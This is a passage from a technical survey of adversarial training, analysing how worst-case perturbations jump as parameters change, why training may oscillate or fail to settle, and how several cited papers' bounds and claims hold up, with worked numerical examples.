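Without the uniqueness condition, the gradient at a worst perturbation may not give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at *any* worst perturbation gives such a direction unless it is zero. They showed that a step along the gradient raises this loss and inferred that a step the opposite way lowers it. The inference fails at a kink, such as the one in $|\theta|$, which rises in both directions from zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which the step against the gradient raises the worst-case loss at every learning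 rate.

Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of the loss with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) at the first and (−1, 1) at the second. If the search finds the first perturbation, gradient descent steps along (−2, −1). This lowers the loss at the first perturbation at a rate of 5 but raises it at the second at a rate of 1, so the second becomes the worst case and the worst-case loss rises. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered the loss at both.

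Exact ties are rare, but a near-tie causes the same trouble if the step is long enough to reverse the order of the two perturbations. An imperfect search is another problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a perturbation well short of the worst can give a misleading update, and notes that people usually stop the search early. Mądry and colleagues argued that if the search ends at a local maximum, the theorem still applies when the permitted set is restricted to a region where that maximum is the worst point. The guarantee then covers only an attacker confined to that region.

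### Competing maxima

Near-ties may be common in image classifiers. As described earlier, repeated searches around one image found maxima that were far apart but had similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight lines between these maxima. It was lower by a constant factor in the middle than at the ends, so the maxima are separate peaks rather than points on one flat ridge.

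When two peaks have almost equal heights, a small update can change which is higher. For example, the loss might be 2.30 at one peak and 2.29 at the other, with derivatives of 3 and −1 with respect to a single parameter. Training uses the gradient at the higher peak, so it lowers the parameter. This reduces the first loss and raises the second until they are equal, after a move of 0.01/4 = 0.0025. Past that point, the worst perturbation is at the other peak and the gradient has jumped from 3 to −1. The difference between the two derivatives, 4, is both the rate at which the gap in loss closes and the size of the jump.

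Proposition 2 of Liu and colleagues, given earlier, bounds the size of such jumps. In the derivation, moving from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ with the perturbation fixed changes the gradient by at most $L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$. Replacing the old worst perturbation with the new one then changes it by at most $L_{\theta x}$ times the distance between them. Two points within $\varepsilon$ of the same input are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, which gives the bound's second term, $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$.

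In their one-parameter example, $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$ with $x=1$, the derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $x'/(1+e^{-\theta x'})$, where $x'$ is the perturbed input. At $\theta=0$, this equals $x'/2$. At that point, the worst-case input switches from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, so the gradient jumps by $\varepsilon$.

The bound is looser than that because $L_{\theta x}$ has to hold for all parameters and inputs. For this loss, $L_{\theta x}$ is about 1.1, so with $\varepsilon=0.6$ the bound permits a jump of 1.3, roughly twice the real one. Liu and colleagues point out that the bound is exact in other cases. One is the quadratic example with $c=0$, where $L_{\theta x}=b=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$ give a jump of 6.

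However, a batch reaches the bound only if its examples jump together. If the gradient of one example in a batch of 128 jumps by 0.6, the batch gradient changes by only 0.005. In a linear model, the jumps coincide because each weight controls the same coordinate of every perturbation. In a deep network, each image has its own peaks, so the jumps need not coincide.

Liu and colleagues tested how much perturbations move in trained CIFAR-10 networks. They shifted the parameters by equal amounts in opposite directions, to $\theta+av$ and $\theta-av$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1 and $a$ is at most 1. They searched for perturbations at both settings and averaged the cosine similarity between them over the training set. When $v$ was a random direction, the perturbations stayed very similar and the error on adversarial examples did not change. When $v$ was the direction of greatest curvature,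 the similarity was much lower and the error rose sharply.

Perturbations can therefore depend strongly on the parameters, but only when the parameters move in certain directions. Because the test used artificial shifts, it doesn't show how much of a real update goes in the sensitive direction. The average similarity could also be the same whether a few perturbations changed a lot or many changed a little. The high similarity along random directions is hard to reconcile with the near-right angles that Mądry and colleagues found between maxima. Liu and colleagues also started each search at random, so if most images had many widely scattered maxima, the starting points alone should have made the perturbations differ.

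A jump in the perturbation need not change the gradient, either. The KL penalty in adversarial regularization is an example. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ depends on the input and the parameters. Reversing the sign of $\delta$ leaves this expression unchanged, so the worst perturbation and its opposite tie, and which one the search finds depends on its random start. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also the same at both, so, to this approximation, the perturbation can jump across the permitted region without affecting the update.

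### Approximate smoothness

Later theory turned Proposition 2 into a definition. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, call a loss $h$ $\eta$-approximately smooth if, for some constant $\beta$ and all pairs of parameters,

$$\|\nabla h(\theta)-\nabla h(\theta')\|\;\le\;\eta+\beta\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

With $\eta=0$, this is ordinary smoothness. A positive $\eta$ allows the gradient to jump by up to $\eta$ between arbitrarily close parameters. By Proposition 2, the worst-case loss satisfies this condition with $\eta=2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$. If the loss were strongly concave in the input, meaning it curved downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the worst perturbation would move smoothly and $\eta$ could be zero. Xiao and colleagues note that strong concavity does not hold in practice.

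They use the definition to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The method imagines two training runs on datasets that differ in one example. If both runs always end at similar parameters, no single example can have much influence, and the average gap between training and test loss must be small. For a smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate, an update on an example that both runs share never drives them further apart. For an approximately smooth loss, an update with learning rate $\alpha$ can add up to $\alpha\eta$ to the distance. After $T$ updates on $n$ training examples, a convex loss whose gradients never exceed length $G$ satisfies

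$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\; G\Big(\eta+\frac{2G}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

More data shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. For instance, suppose $G=1$, $\eta=0.1$, $n=50{,}000$, and the learning rates add up to 10. The jumps then contribute 1 to the bound, and the finite dataset contributes 0.0004. These are upper limits, and real training might stay far below them.

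Later papers have used and extended this definition. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, includes a stability proof that assumes approximate smoothness, and *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) derives similar properties for distributed training. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, extend the definition from the gradient to the curvature. They state that if the curvature of the ordinary loss changes slowly with the parameters and the input, the curvature of the worst-case loss can jump by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.

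The quadratic example shows that the extension can hold only for curvature measured with the perturbation fixed. In that example, the curvature of the ordinary loss in $\theta$ is 1 for every $\theta$ and $\delta$, so the extension would allow no jump in curvature. But with $\varepsilon=1$ and $c=1$, the curvature of the worst-case loss drops from 10 to 1 where the perturbation reaches its limit.

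Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, makes the more basic objection that the derivation of $\eta$ uses only the fact that perturbations stay within the radius. $\eta$ is therefore the same for any rule that chooses perturbations within that radius, even one that never perturbs the input and so causes no jumps. This means $\eta$ can't explain why one search method would make training less stable than another with the same radius.

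Tian instead measures how far the perturbation moves per unit of parameter change and calls this expansiveness. For a rule $J$ that assigns a perturbed input to each setting of the parameters, it is the largest value of

$$\frac{\|J(\theta_1)-J(\theta_2)\|}{\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|}$$

over all examples and all pairs of parameters more than a distance $r$ apart. Ignoring closer pairs keeps the number finite when $J$ jumps. In the quadratic example without a radius, the expansiveness would be 3.

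### The sign step

Expansiveness also shows what the search procedure adds to the movement. Suppose each ascent step first applies a function $S$ to the gradient and then moves the input by $\alpha$ times the result. Let $s$ be the steepest slope of $S$, and let $\Gamma_\theta$ and $\Gamma_x$ limit how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. Tian proves that the expansiveness after $K$ steps is at most

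$$\alpha s\,\Gamma_\theta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(1+\alpha s\,\Gamma_x)^k.$$

A change in the parameters slightly alters the first ascent step. The second step then starts from a different point, where the gradient is also different, and each further step can widen the gap. If $\alpha s\,\Gamma_x=0.5$, the sum in the bound is 4.75 for three steps and about 113 for ten. A longer search gets closer to the worst perturbation, but under this bound its result may also change more when the parameters change.

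The bound is useless for the sign function, because $s$ is infinite. The sign function turns a gradient of 0.0001 into a full step up and a gradient of −0.0001 into a full step down, whereas a step proportional to the gradient would be almost the same for both. With the CIFAR-10 settings described earlier, this change of sign puts the pixel four brightness levels from where it would otherwise have been after a single step. If the gradient keeps its new sign, the pixel can finish at the opposite limit, 16 levels away.

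Mądry and colleagues chose the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to set. It is also the direction of steepest ascent under an $\ell_\infty$ limit on each step. The $\ell_2$ version divides the gradient by its length. It also changes abruptly when the whole gradient is close to zero, but it is much less sensitive to single pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, Tian's lower bound on the steepest slope is about 55 times as high for the sign as for the $\ell_2$ version, if every entry of the gradient has at least some fixed magnitude.

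When the loss gradient at a pixel is near zero, flipping the sign of the perturbation there has little effect on the loss, to first order. The flip can still change the parameter gradient, which depends on the input through $L_{\theta x}$. The sign step can therefore move perturbations even where both directions give nearly the same loss.

To test whether this matters, Tian replaced the sign with the smooth function $\tanh(\gamma g)$, where $g$ is the gradient for one pixel. This function is almost identical to the sign when $\gamma$ is large and more gradual when $\gamma$ is small. On CIFAR-10, lowering $\gamma$ narrowed the gap between training and test error. After a cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, test error under the training attack rose with $\gamma=10^5$ but not with $\gamma=10$. Such a rise is typical of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls late in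 training.

Tian attributes the difference to expansiveness, but lowering $\gamma$ also weakens the attack. When pixel gradients are small, $\tanh(\gamma g)$ produces much shorter steps than the sign function, and the perturbation may never reach its limit. Networks trained this way remained vulnerable to the ordinary sign-based attack even on their own training images. The smaller gap could therefore come from perturbations that respond more gradually to the parameters or that do less harm.

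## What do moving perturbations do to training over many steps?

Suppose a linear classifier with two weights, starting at (1, 0.1), trains on one example, $x=(2,\,0.1)$ with $y=1$, under an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1. The first weight stays positive, so the first entry of the worst perturbation is always −0.5. The second entry depends on the sign of the second weight.

| Update | First weight | Second weight | Second entry of $\delta^*$ | Worst-case loss | Gradient norm |
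|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | −0.5 | 0.209 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 1.283 | 0.025 | −0.5 | 0.138 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 1.475 | −0.027 | +0.5 | 0.105 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 1.625 | 0.033 | −0.5 | 0.085 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 1.747 | 0.001 | −0.5 | 0.070 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 1.849 | −0.026 | +0.5 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 1.939 | 0.009 | −0.5 | 0.053 | 0.081 |
| 7 | 2.017 | −0.011 | +0.5 | 0.048 | 0.075 |

The second weight cannot stay on one side of zero because the perturbation radius, 0.5, is larger than the weight's input, 0.1. While the weight is positive, the perturbed input is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the update lowers the weight. Once the weight is negative, the perturbed input is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the update raises it. The perturbation changes sign five times in seven updates.

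These flips do little harm. The loss and the gradient norm both fall at every update, because the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, the probability of the wrong label on the perturbed input. A flip by itself turns the gradient by about 37 degrees but changes its norm by only 4%.

If the example has 100 inputs of 0.1 instead of one, each with its own weight starting at 0.1, all 100 weights get the same update and cross zero together. At successive steps, the loss is 2.58, 12.60, 7.38 and 0.02, and the gradient norm is 3.9, 6.2, 4.3 and 0.12. Each time the weights change sign, the gradient turns by about 145 degrees, which nearly reverses it.

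The example's robust margin is its score after the worst perturbation, and the loss falls as this margin grows. At each update, growth in the first weight adds $2.25(1-p)$ to the margin, while each small weight that crosses zero subtracts at most $0.24(1-p)$. The small weights can therefore outweigh the first weight's contribution only if at least ten of them cross in the same update.

### A loss that never stops rising and falling

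For any radius $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 2 and any number of updates $T$ above $64/\varepsilon$, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset of one example. Its first input is 2, and its other $16T^4$ inputs all equal $1/(4T^2)$, far below the radius. They prove that when gradient descent starts from zero weights and uses any constant learning rate, the worst-case loss is still at least $\ln(1+\varepsilon/192)$ after $T$ updates, and that the loss rises infinitely many times if training continues forever.

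The small inputs are identical and their weights all start at zero, so these weights stay equal throughout and oscillate as one. The proof that the loss keeps rising follows them through three consecutive points at which they are positive, negative and positive again. Late in training, $1-p$ hardly changes from one update to the next, and over such a span the robust margin changes by approximately

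$$2\eta(1-p)\big[(2-\varepsilon)^2-(4\varepsilon T^2-1)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first term in the brackets is the progress of the large weight. The second is the damage from the small ones, which don't return to where they started: the push up from below zero is slightly stronger than the push down from above. The damage is always greater for these datasets, so at least one of the two updates must raise the loss. Such spans recur forever because the updates, though they shrink, add up to an infinite distance, and the small weights can never stay on one side of zero.

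A lower learning rate makes the rises smaller but does not prevent them, since it scales the progress and the damage equally. The rises also shrink as training succeeds, roughly in proportion to the square of the loss. In the simulation with 100 small inputs, where the same argument applies, two updates raise a loss of 0.001 by about 0.0000035. The loss can therefore rise infinitely often and still tend to zero, as it does here. With inputs of 0.1 and a radius of 0.5, 57 small inputs are enough to make the rises recur.

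The lower bound on the loss has stricter conditions. For a radius of 0.5, the smallest permitted $T$ is 129, and the example then has about 4.4 billion inputs. The proof guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.0026, compared with 0.69 at the start. But at any learning rate above about 0.0083, the loss after 129 updates is at least 17. Large steps make the small weights swing too widely, and with small steps the first weight has too little time to grow.

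The dataset depends on the time budget, so the theorem does not describe a dataset on which training fails forever. Feng and Paudice also prove that gradient descent with any constant learning rate drives the worst-case loss to zero on every fixed dataset that a linear model can classify correctly despite the perturbations. The loss falls at a rate of about $1/t$, apart from logarithmic factors. The weights turn towards the direction with the largest robust margin, but very slowly. The error in direction shrinks in proportion to $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, a ratio that is still 0.19 after a million updates.

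No single convergence rate holds for all such datasets. As $T$ grows, the length of the constructed example stays at $\sqrt5$ and its best robust margin stays at $2-\varepsilon$, so by these measures the problem never gets harder. Only the number of inputs, $d$, increases. The constants in the convergence proof contain $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, the Euclidean length of a perturbation that changes every input by the maximum allowed amount, $\varepsilon$.

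Feng and Paudice contrast adversarial training with ordinary training, citing a theorem from *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024). Without perturbations, the loss may rise and fall at first, but after some finite time it never rises again. The early oscillation is useful because a learning rate proportional to the number of steps, $T$, reduces the loss to about $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$. With perturbations, there may be no time after which the loss only falls, and no constant learning rate guarantees the faster convergence.

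Every update in this construction uses the whole dataset, which is a single example, so neither sampling noise nor gradient variance contributes to the oscillation. The construction therefore shows that perturbations that follow the parameters can destabilize training. However, the oscillation depends on many weights crossing zero at the same update, and on the $\ell_\infty$ limit, under which each crossing moves one entry of the perturbation from one end of its range to the other.

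### Least squares with a Euclidean limit

An $\ell_2$ limit removes these separate flips, but not the difficulty of settling down. Take a regression model with one weight $w$, one input of 1 and a target of 1, and let the perturbation change the input by up to 0.5. The error on the clean input is $w-1$, and the perturbation can add $0.5|w|$ to its size, so the worst-case loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(|w-1|+0.5|w|\big)^2 .$$

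The loss has its minimum at $w=1$. The gradient is 0.75 just above 1 and −0.25 just below 1. If training starts at 1.05 with a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the minimum goes from 0.050 to 0.036, 0.010, 0.015, and 0.063, and never settles. Ordinary least squares would shrink the distance by a tenth at every update, because its gradient, $w-1$, vanishes at the solution.

Sabelli analyses the same loss with many weights. Inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, each update uses one new example, and the model computes the worst perturbation exactly. Sabelli asks how large the learning rate can be while an update still brings the weights closer to the minimizer of the worst-case loss. For ordinary least squares without noise in the targets, this limit is the same for all values of the weights. In adversarial training, the limit falls to zero at the minimizer, so no constant learning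 rate guarantees that the weights keep getting closer to it.

Sabelli's explanation of how the dynamics change is also more specific than "less smooth". Let $q=\|w\|/e$, where $e$ is the root-mean-square error on clean inputs. The gradient of the average worst-case loss equals the ordinary least-squares gradient plus an $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights, with an effective learning rate and an effective penalty strength of

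$$\gamma_{\text{eff}}=\gamma\,(1+\kappa q),\qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\kappa/q}{1+\kappa q},\qquad \kappa=\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. As the model fits the data, $e$ falls and $q$ rises, so the effective learning rate goes up and the penalty goes down.

Sabelli's formulas give the following values for a radius of 0.1, uncorrelated inputs with a variance of 1, true weights of length 1, and an error at right angles to them. At this radius, the true weights also minimize the worst-case loss. (The learning rates are on Sabelli's scale, which divides them by the number of inputs before each update.)

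| Distance from the minimizer | $\gamma_{\text{eff}}/\gamma$ | $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ | Largest learning rate that still brings the weights closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.060 | 1.89 |
| 0.05 | 2.60 | 0.0054 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 8.98 | 0.0012 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary training, any distance | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adversarial training speeds up near the solution, where it should slow down, because the worst-case error on an example is its clean error plus $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Even an example that the model predicts perfectly therefore produces a gradient that does not vanish. These gradients average to zero at the minimizer, but a step on a single example still moves the weights away from it.

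The equivalence also holds approximately for the noise in training. Sabelli compares adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent on ordinary least squares whose learning rate and penalty follow the formulas above. The two processes have the same average motion, but one noise coefficient is $\varepsilon^2/2$ in one and $\varepsilon^2/\pi$ in the other. As long as the loss and the weights stay within fixed positive bounds, the resulting gap in clean loss and weight size over a fixed stretch of training is at most $\varepsilon^2(1/2-1/\pi)$ times a constant that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Simulations of the two processes agree closely.

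If $q$ converges, training with many inputs ends at the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed $\ell_2$ penalty. The learned weights are almost the same as without perturbations in directions where the input variance is much larger than the final $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, and shrink towards zero where it is much smaller.

Sabelli also derives the learning rate that reduces the distance to the minimizer fastest, which is half the limit in the last column of the table. Using this rate requires knowing the minimizer, so it serves as a benchmark rather than a practical schedule.

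Ordinary training can also lack a suitable constant learning rate. Sabelli's formula gives the same result with a radius of zero if the targets are noisy, because the gradients of single examples then also stay nonzero at the solution. In this respect a perturbation acts much like a label error. Any perturbation that keeps the worst-case errors away from zero has this effect, whether or not it jumps.

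### Must the gradients stay large?

For nonlinear models, Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues addresses whether gradients fade. It builds on their bound on gradient jumps, $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$, where $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast the parameter gradient can change with the input. Assume that the stochastic gradient is correct on average and has bounded variance, and that training takes $T$ updates with a constant learning rate of $1/(L_{\theta\theta}\sqrt T)$. For large enough $T$ and any $\gamma\ge2$ (here just a number), the theorem states that the share of updates with a large true gradient satisfies

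$$P\big(\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_t)\|>\gamma\,\varepsilon L_{\theta x}\big)<\frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}.$$

The proof adds up the progress from all the updates. Each update lowers the loss in proportion to the squared gradient norm, but a jump in the gradient during the update can cancel part of this progress, in proportion to the norm itself. Because the loss cannot fall below its minimum, the gradient norm cannot stay far above the value where the two effects balance.

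There is an algebra slip in the last line. Rearranging the inequality before it gives $4/(\gamma-2)^2$, which is weaker:

| $\gamma$ | Bound as published | Bound that the proof supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.063 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the published bound is uninformative at $\gamma=2$, and the corrected one is also uninformative at $\gamma=4$. At $\gamma=10$ the two bounds are close, and both still imply that gradients many times larger than $\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ must be rare.

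The proof's second gap is that Liu and colleagues replace the average norm of the stochastic gradient with the norm of the true gradient. This is a poor approximation near a minimum, where sampling noise can be much larger than the true gradient. Without this approximation, the argument leaves an extra term that is proportional to $\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ and the size of the noise, and that does not disappear as $T$ grows.

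More importantly, the theorem gives only an upper bound. Liu and colleagues conclude that gradients in adversarial training are "non-vanishing", but they prove only that the usual guarantee of vanishing gradients no longer follows. They also write that the probability of a large gradient grows quadratically with $\varepsilon$, but they show this only for the bound. The two linear examples show that the gradient may or may not vanish. In the classifier, the perturbation flips forever, but the gradient still tends to zero because $1-p$ does. In the one-weight regression, the gradient keeps switching between values near 0.75 and −0.25.

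Late in training, the measured gradient norm increased with the radius, which supports the claim for the networks in those experiments. The theorem doesn't predict this increase, and it doesn't cover how much the norm varies from one update to the next.

### An approximation that smooths the jumps away

Gu and Guo had earlier approximated adversarial training by a stochastic differential equation, in which the parameters move continuously under a steady drift and random noise. Their approximation needs a small learning rate. They also replace the hard limit on the perturbation with a penalty on its size, because projection back to the radius has no simple continuous counterpart. Sabelli's analysis uses such an equation too, but it relies on a large number of inputs for its accuracy and allows large learning rates.

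Gu and Guo use the same learning rate $\eta$ for the perturbation and the parameters. After $K$ ascent steps from zero, the perturbation is approximately $K\eta$ times the average input gradient of the batch. Substituting this into the parameter update gives a drift that lowers the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to its input, with a weight proportional to $K\eta$. Over a fixed training time, the approximation error in the average of any suitably smooth quantity is at most a constant times $\eta^2$. They also prove that the distribution of the parameters converges exponentially fast to a unique stationary distribution. This result requires a bounded drift and a sufficient pull back towards zero when the parameters become large. An $\ell_2$ penalty on the parameters can supply that pull.

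In this approximation, the noise has the same formula as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent because the perturbation shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, so in the limit it cannot flip or jump. In practice the radius is fixed, and an image perturbation of 8 brightness levels remains 8 levels however small the learning rate becomes. The approximation therefore leaves out the behaviour that matters for instability, so the matching formula is not evidence that perturbations add no noise to the gradients.

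### Oscillating without cycling

Min-max problems are well known for a different kind of instability, in which the two variables cycle around the solution. The standard example is the loss $L(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta$, where $\theta$ is updated to lower the loss and $\delta$ to raise it. The solution is $\theta=\delta=0$. Suppose both take gradient steps with step size 0.1, starting from $\theta=0.55$ and $\delta=0$. While $\theta$ is positive, $\delta$ grows. A positive $\delta$ pushes $\theta$ down through zero, then $\delta$ starts to fall, and the cycle continues.

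If the two players move simultaneously, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01. One revolution takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by a factor of about 1.37, so the pair spirals outwards. If they alternate, each responding to the other's latest move, they keep circling at a nearly constant distance.

Adversarial training would solve for $\delta$ before every update of $\theta$. With a radius of 1, the worst perturbation is 1 when $\theta$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. From 0.55, $\theta$ goes to 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. The perturbation then jumps between −1 and 1 at every step, but gradient descent is stepping back and forth across a kink in a single function of $\theta$, as with the small weights in the classifier, and not cycling as it did above.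 The remedies therefore differ. A learning rate that shrinks over time shrinks the oscillation, whereas simultaneous steps move away from the solution at any constant learning rate.

Even an incomplete search for $\delta$ can prevent cycling if it restarts from zero before each update. For example, seven steps of 0.1 bring $\delta$ to $0.7\theta$, short of the limit, and the update then multiplies $\theta$ by 0.93. The parameter approaches zero smoothly, without crossing it. Cycling requires $\delta$ to keep its value between updates, so that it depends on past values of $\theta$ as well as the current one. Standard PGD training discards each perturbation after one update, but methods that carry perturbations over reintroduce this dependence on past values.

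## Are changing parameters really the cause?

Zuo and colleagues explain the swings in gradient norm with a chain of four claims:

1. The search computes each perturbation at the current parameters.
2. The parameters change between one visit to an example and the next.
3. The perturbations of an example therefore vary widely, and the model has to adapt to "drastically different adversarial directions".
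4. The stochastic gradients swing as a result.

The first two claims hold by construction. In the German–English experiment, the dataset has 161,000 sentence pairs and each batch has about 2,500, so roughly 64 parameter updates pass before a pair is used again. Whether 64 updates are enough to change a perturbation's direction is an empirical question that Zuo and colleagues did not test. They could have tested it with little extra computation. ARCH averages each old perturbation with the new one when it refreshes its store, so both are already in memory and only their cosine similarity would need to be calculated.

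The last claim also has a timing problem. The old and new perturbations of a sentence are an epoch apart, whereas the plots show changes from one update to the next, between batches of different sentences. For changing parameters to cause these changes, a few updates would have to alter the perturbations of many sentences together, as happens in a linear classifier when shared weights cross zero. ARCH also does not make the perturbations within a batch more consistent in this respect. If training reshuffles the data every epoch, a batch in ARCH mixes perturbations computed at many different parameter settings, while all the perturbations in a SMART batch come from the same setting.

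### How much do perturbations change between epochs?

In image classifiers, perturbations keep most of their effect for several epochs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, compared an adversarially trained network with copies of it saved in the three preceding epochs. They computed adversarial examples on each copy and tested them on the later network, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured transfer with two ratios, one comparing how many of these examples the two networks misclassify and the other comparing their losses. Both ratios exceeded 0.93 for all three copies. Adversarial examples transferred less well between networks trained in the same way with different random seeds.

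Zheng and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that parameters fluctuate very little between neighbouring epochs. Their result is hard to reconcile with "drastically different" directions, but it measures the loss that old perturbations cause, not their direction. Suppose the clean loss is 0.6 on both networks, and the worst perturbation raises it to 1.2 on each. An old perturbation that had lost all its effect would still score 0.5. One that scores 0.93 raises the loss to 1.116, which is 86% of the way from 0.6 to 1.2. If the loss is linear in the perturbation and every pixel matters equally, 7% of the pixels now have the wrong sign. Many more could have changed if the wrong signs are at pixels that barely affect the loss.

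Mądry and colleagues found that a single image can have several maxima that are far apart but have similar losses, so a new search can also find a quite different perturbation while the old one remains harmful.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives more evidence about whether the harmful directions change. They carried each perturbation over to the next epoch's network and added one ascent step there. On CIFAR-10, ten steps on ten successive networks reached the same loss as a 12-step search on the last network alone. On MNIST, 40 such steps matched a 35-step search. If the harmful directions had changed drastically between epochs, the steps would have partly cancelled. So a maximum near a stored perturbation appears to persist for many epochs. A search from a new random start may still end at a different maximum, but that is due to the random start, and the change in parameters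 need not have contributed.

Perturbations may transfer less well in the setting that Zuo and colleagues studied. Zheng and colleagues note that parameters change drastically early in training, which makes early perturbations useless later. Their search for perturbations also raises the loss against the correct label, which never changes. They avoided the TRADES approach of pushing the prediction away from the clean prediction, because the clean prediction changes between epochs. The KL penalty in ARCH uses this changing prediction as its reference.

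*Make Some Noise* (2022) shows the average perturbation of the same test image over epochs 2 to 8 of training and over epochs 24 to 30. With ten-step PGD, the averages remained consistent and interpretable, whereas perturbations with unrelated directions would have averaged out to something like noise. However, averaging hides the differences between perturbations, so the pictures do not show how much they varied.

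In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) measured how much the perturbations changed, using the mean squared difference between the perturbations of the same batch in consecutive epochs. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a faster search that takes one large sign step from a random start. This kind of training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses within a single epoch. When accuracy collapsed, this difference jumped, and the parameters moved unusually far in the same epoch. Setting the smallest 35% of each image's input gradients to zero before taking the sign prevented both the collapse and the jump.

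A slight change in the parameters can flip a gradient's sign only if the gradient is small, so this experiment comes close to intervening on the link between parameters and perturbations. The result is still ambiguous because each measurement combines the change in parameters with a new random start, and because part of the improvement follows arithmetically from zeroing gradients. A pixel with a zeroed gradient keeps its random starting value, and the squared difference between two such values averages $2\varepsilon^2/3$. The step is long enough to move each of the remaining pixels to one of its limits. If both signs are equally likely there, the average squared difference is $2\varepsilon^2$, three times as large.

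Golgooni and colleagues' theory does not explain the collapse. They differentiate the perturbation with respect to the parameters, find an infinite term wherever an input gradient is exactly zero, and infer that the parameters may receive a huge update. But training treats the perturbation as a constant, so the update never includes this term.

### Four sources of variation

Gradients vary for reasons other than changing parameters. Over a stretch of training with batches of $B$ independently drawn examples, the expected squared distance between the batch gradient and its overall mean is

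$$\frac{V_{\text{examples}}+V_{\text{starts}}}{B}+V_{\text{drift}}.$$

$V_{\text{examples}}$ measures how much gradients differ between examples, after averaging over random starts. $V_{\text{starts}}$ measures how much they differ for one example when the search starts from different points. Both are computed with the parameters fixed, then averaged over the stretch. $V_{\text{drift}}$ measures how much the average gradient moves as the parameters change.

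For instance, suppose a model has one parameter and is trained on two equally common images. Depending on the random start, the first image gives a gradient of 2 or 4 and the second gives 8 or 10. Later in training, every gradient is larger by 2. $V_{\text{examples}}$ is then 9, $V_{\text{starts}}$ is 1, and $V_{\text{drift}}$ over the two periods is also 1. Drift contributes 1 of the total variance of 11 with a batch of one, and 1 of 1.1 with a batch of 100.

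Drift is therefore a more plausible cause in the translation experiments, with about 2,500 sentence pairs per batch, than in image training with batches of 128. But $V_{\text{drift}}$ also includes movement that would occur in ordinary training, while Zuo and colleagues' claim concerns only the part that comes from new perturbations. In the earlier quadratic example, the new perturbation accounted for nine-tenths of the change in the gradient, but there is no such figure for a neural network.

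Incomplete ascent, the fourth source, has no separate term. A search that stops too early biases the average gradient, and it can raise $V_{\text{starts}}$ because the result still depends on where the search began. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure of how far a search is from finished. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit it equals

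$$c=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L,$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient at the perturbed image. A pixel contributes nothing if it is at the limit towards which its gradient points, or if its gradient is zero. At the opposite limit, it contributes $2\varepsilon$ times the size of its gradient.

If the loss curves downward everywhere in the input, with curvature at least $\mu$, the perturbation is within $\sqrt{c/\mu}$ of the worst one. Wang and colleagues show that the error in the parameter gradient is then at most $L_{\theta x}\sqrt{c/\mu}$, where $L_{\theta x}$ again limits how fast that gradient changes with the input. Neural networks do not satisfy the curvature condition, so the bound is at best a guide for them.

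Wang and colleagues also tracked $c$ during 120 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step search. It was much lower at epoch 10 than at epoch 60, so the same search became less complete as training went on. But a larger input gradient also raises $c$, even if the same pixels are in the wrong place. The distributions of $c$ at epochs 60 and 100 overlapped, which makes incomplete ascent a doubtful explanation for the late rise in gradient variance that Dabouei and colleagues found, although the two studies used different networks.

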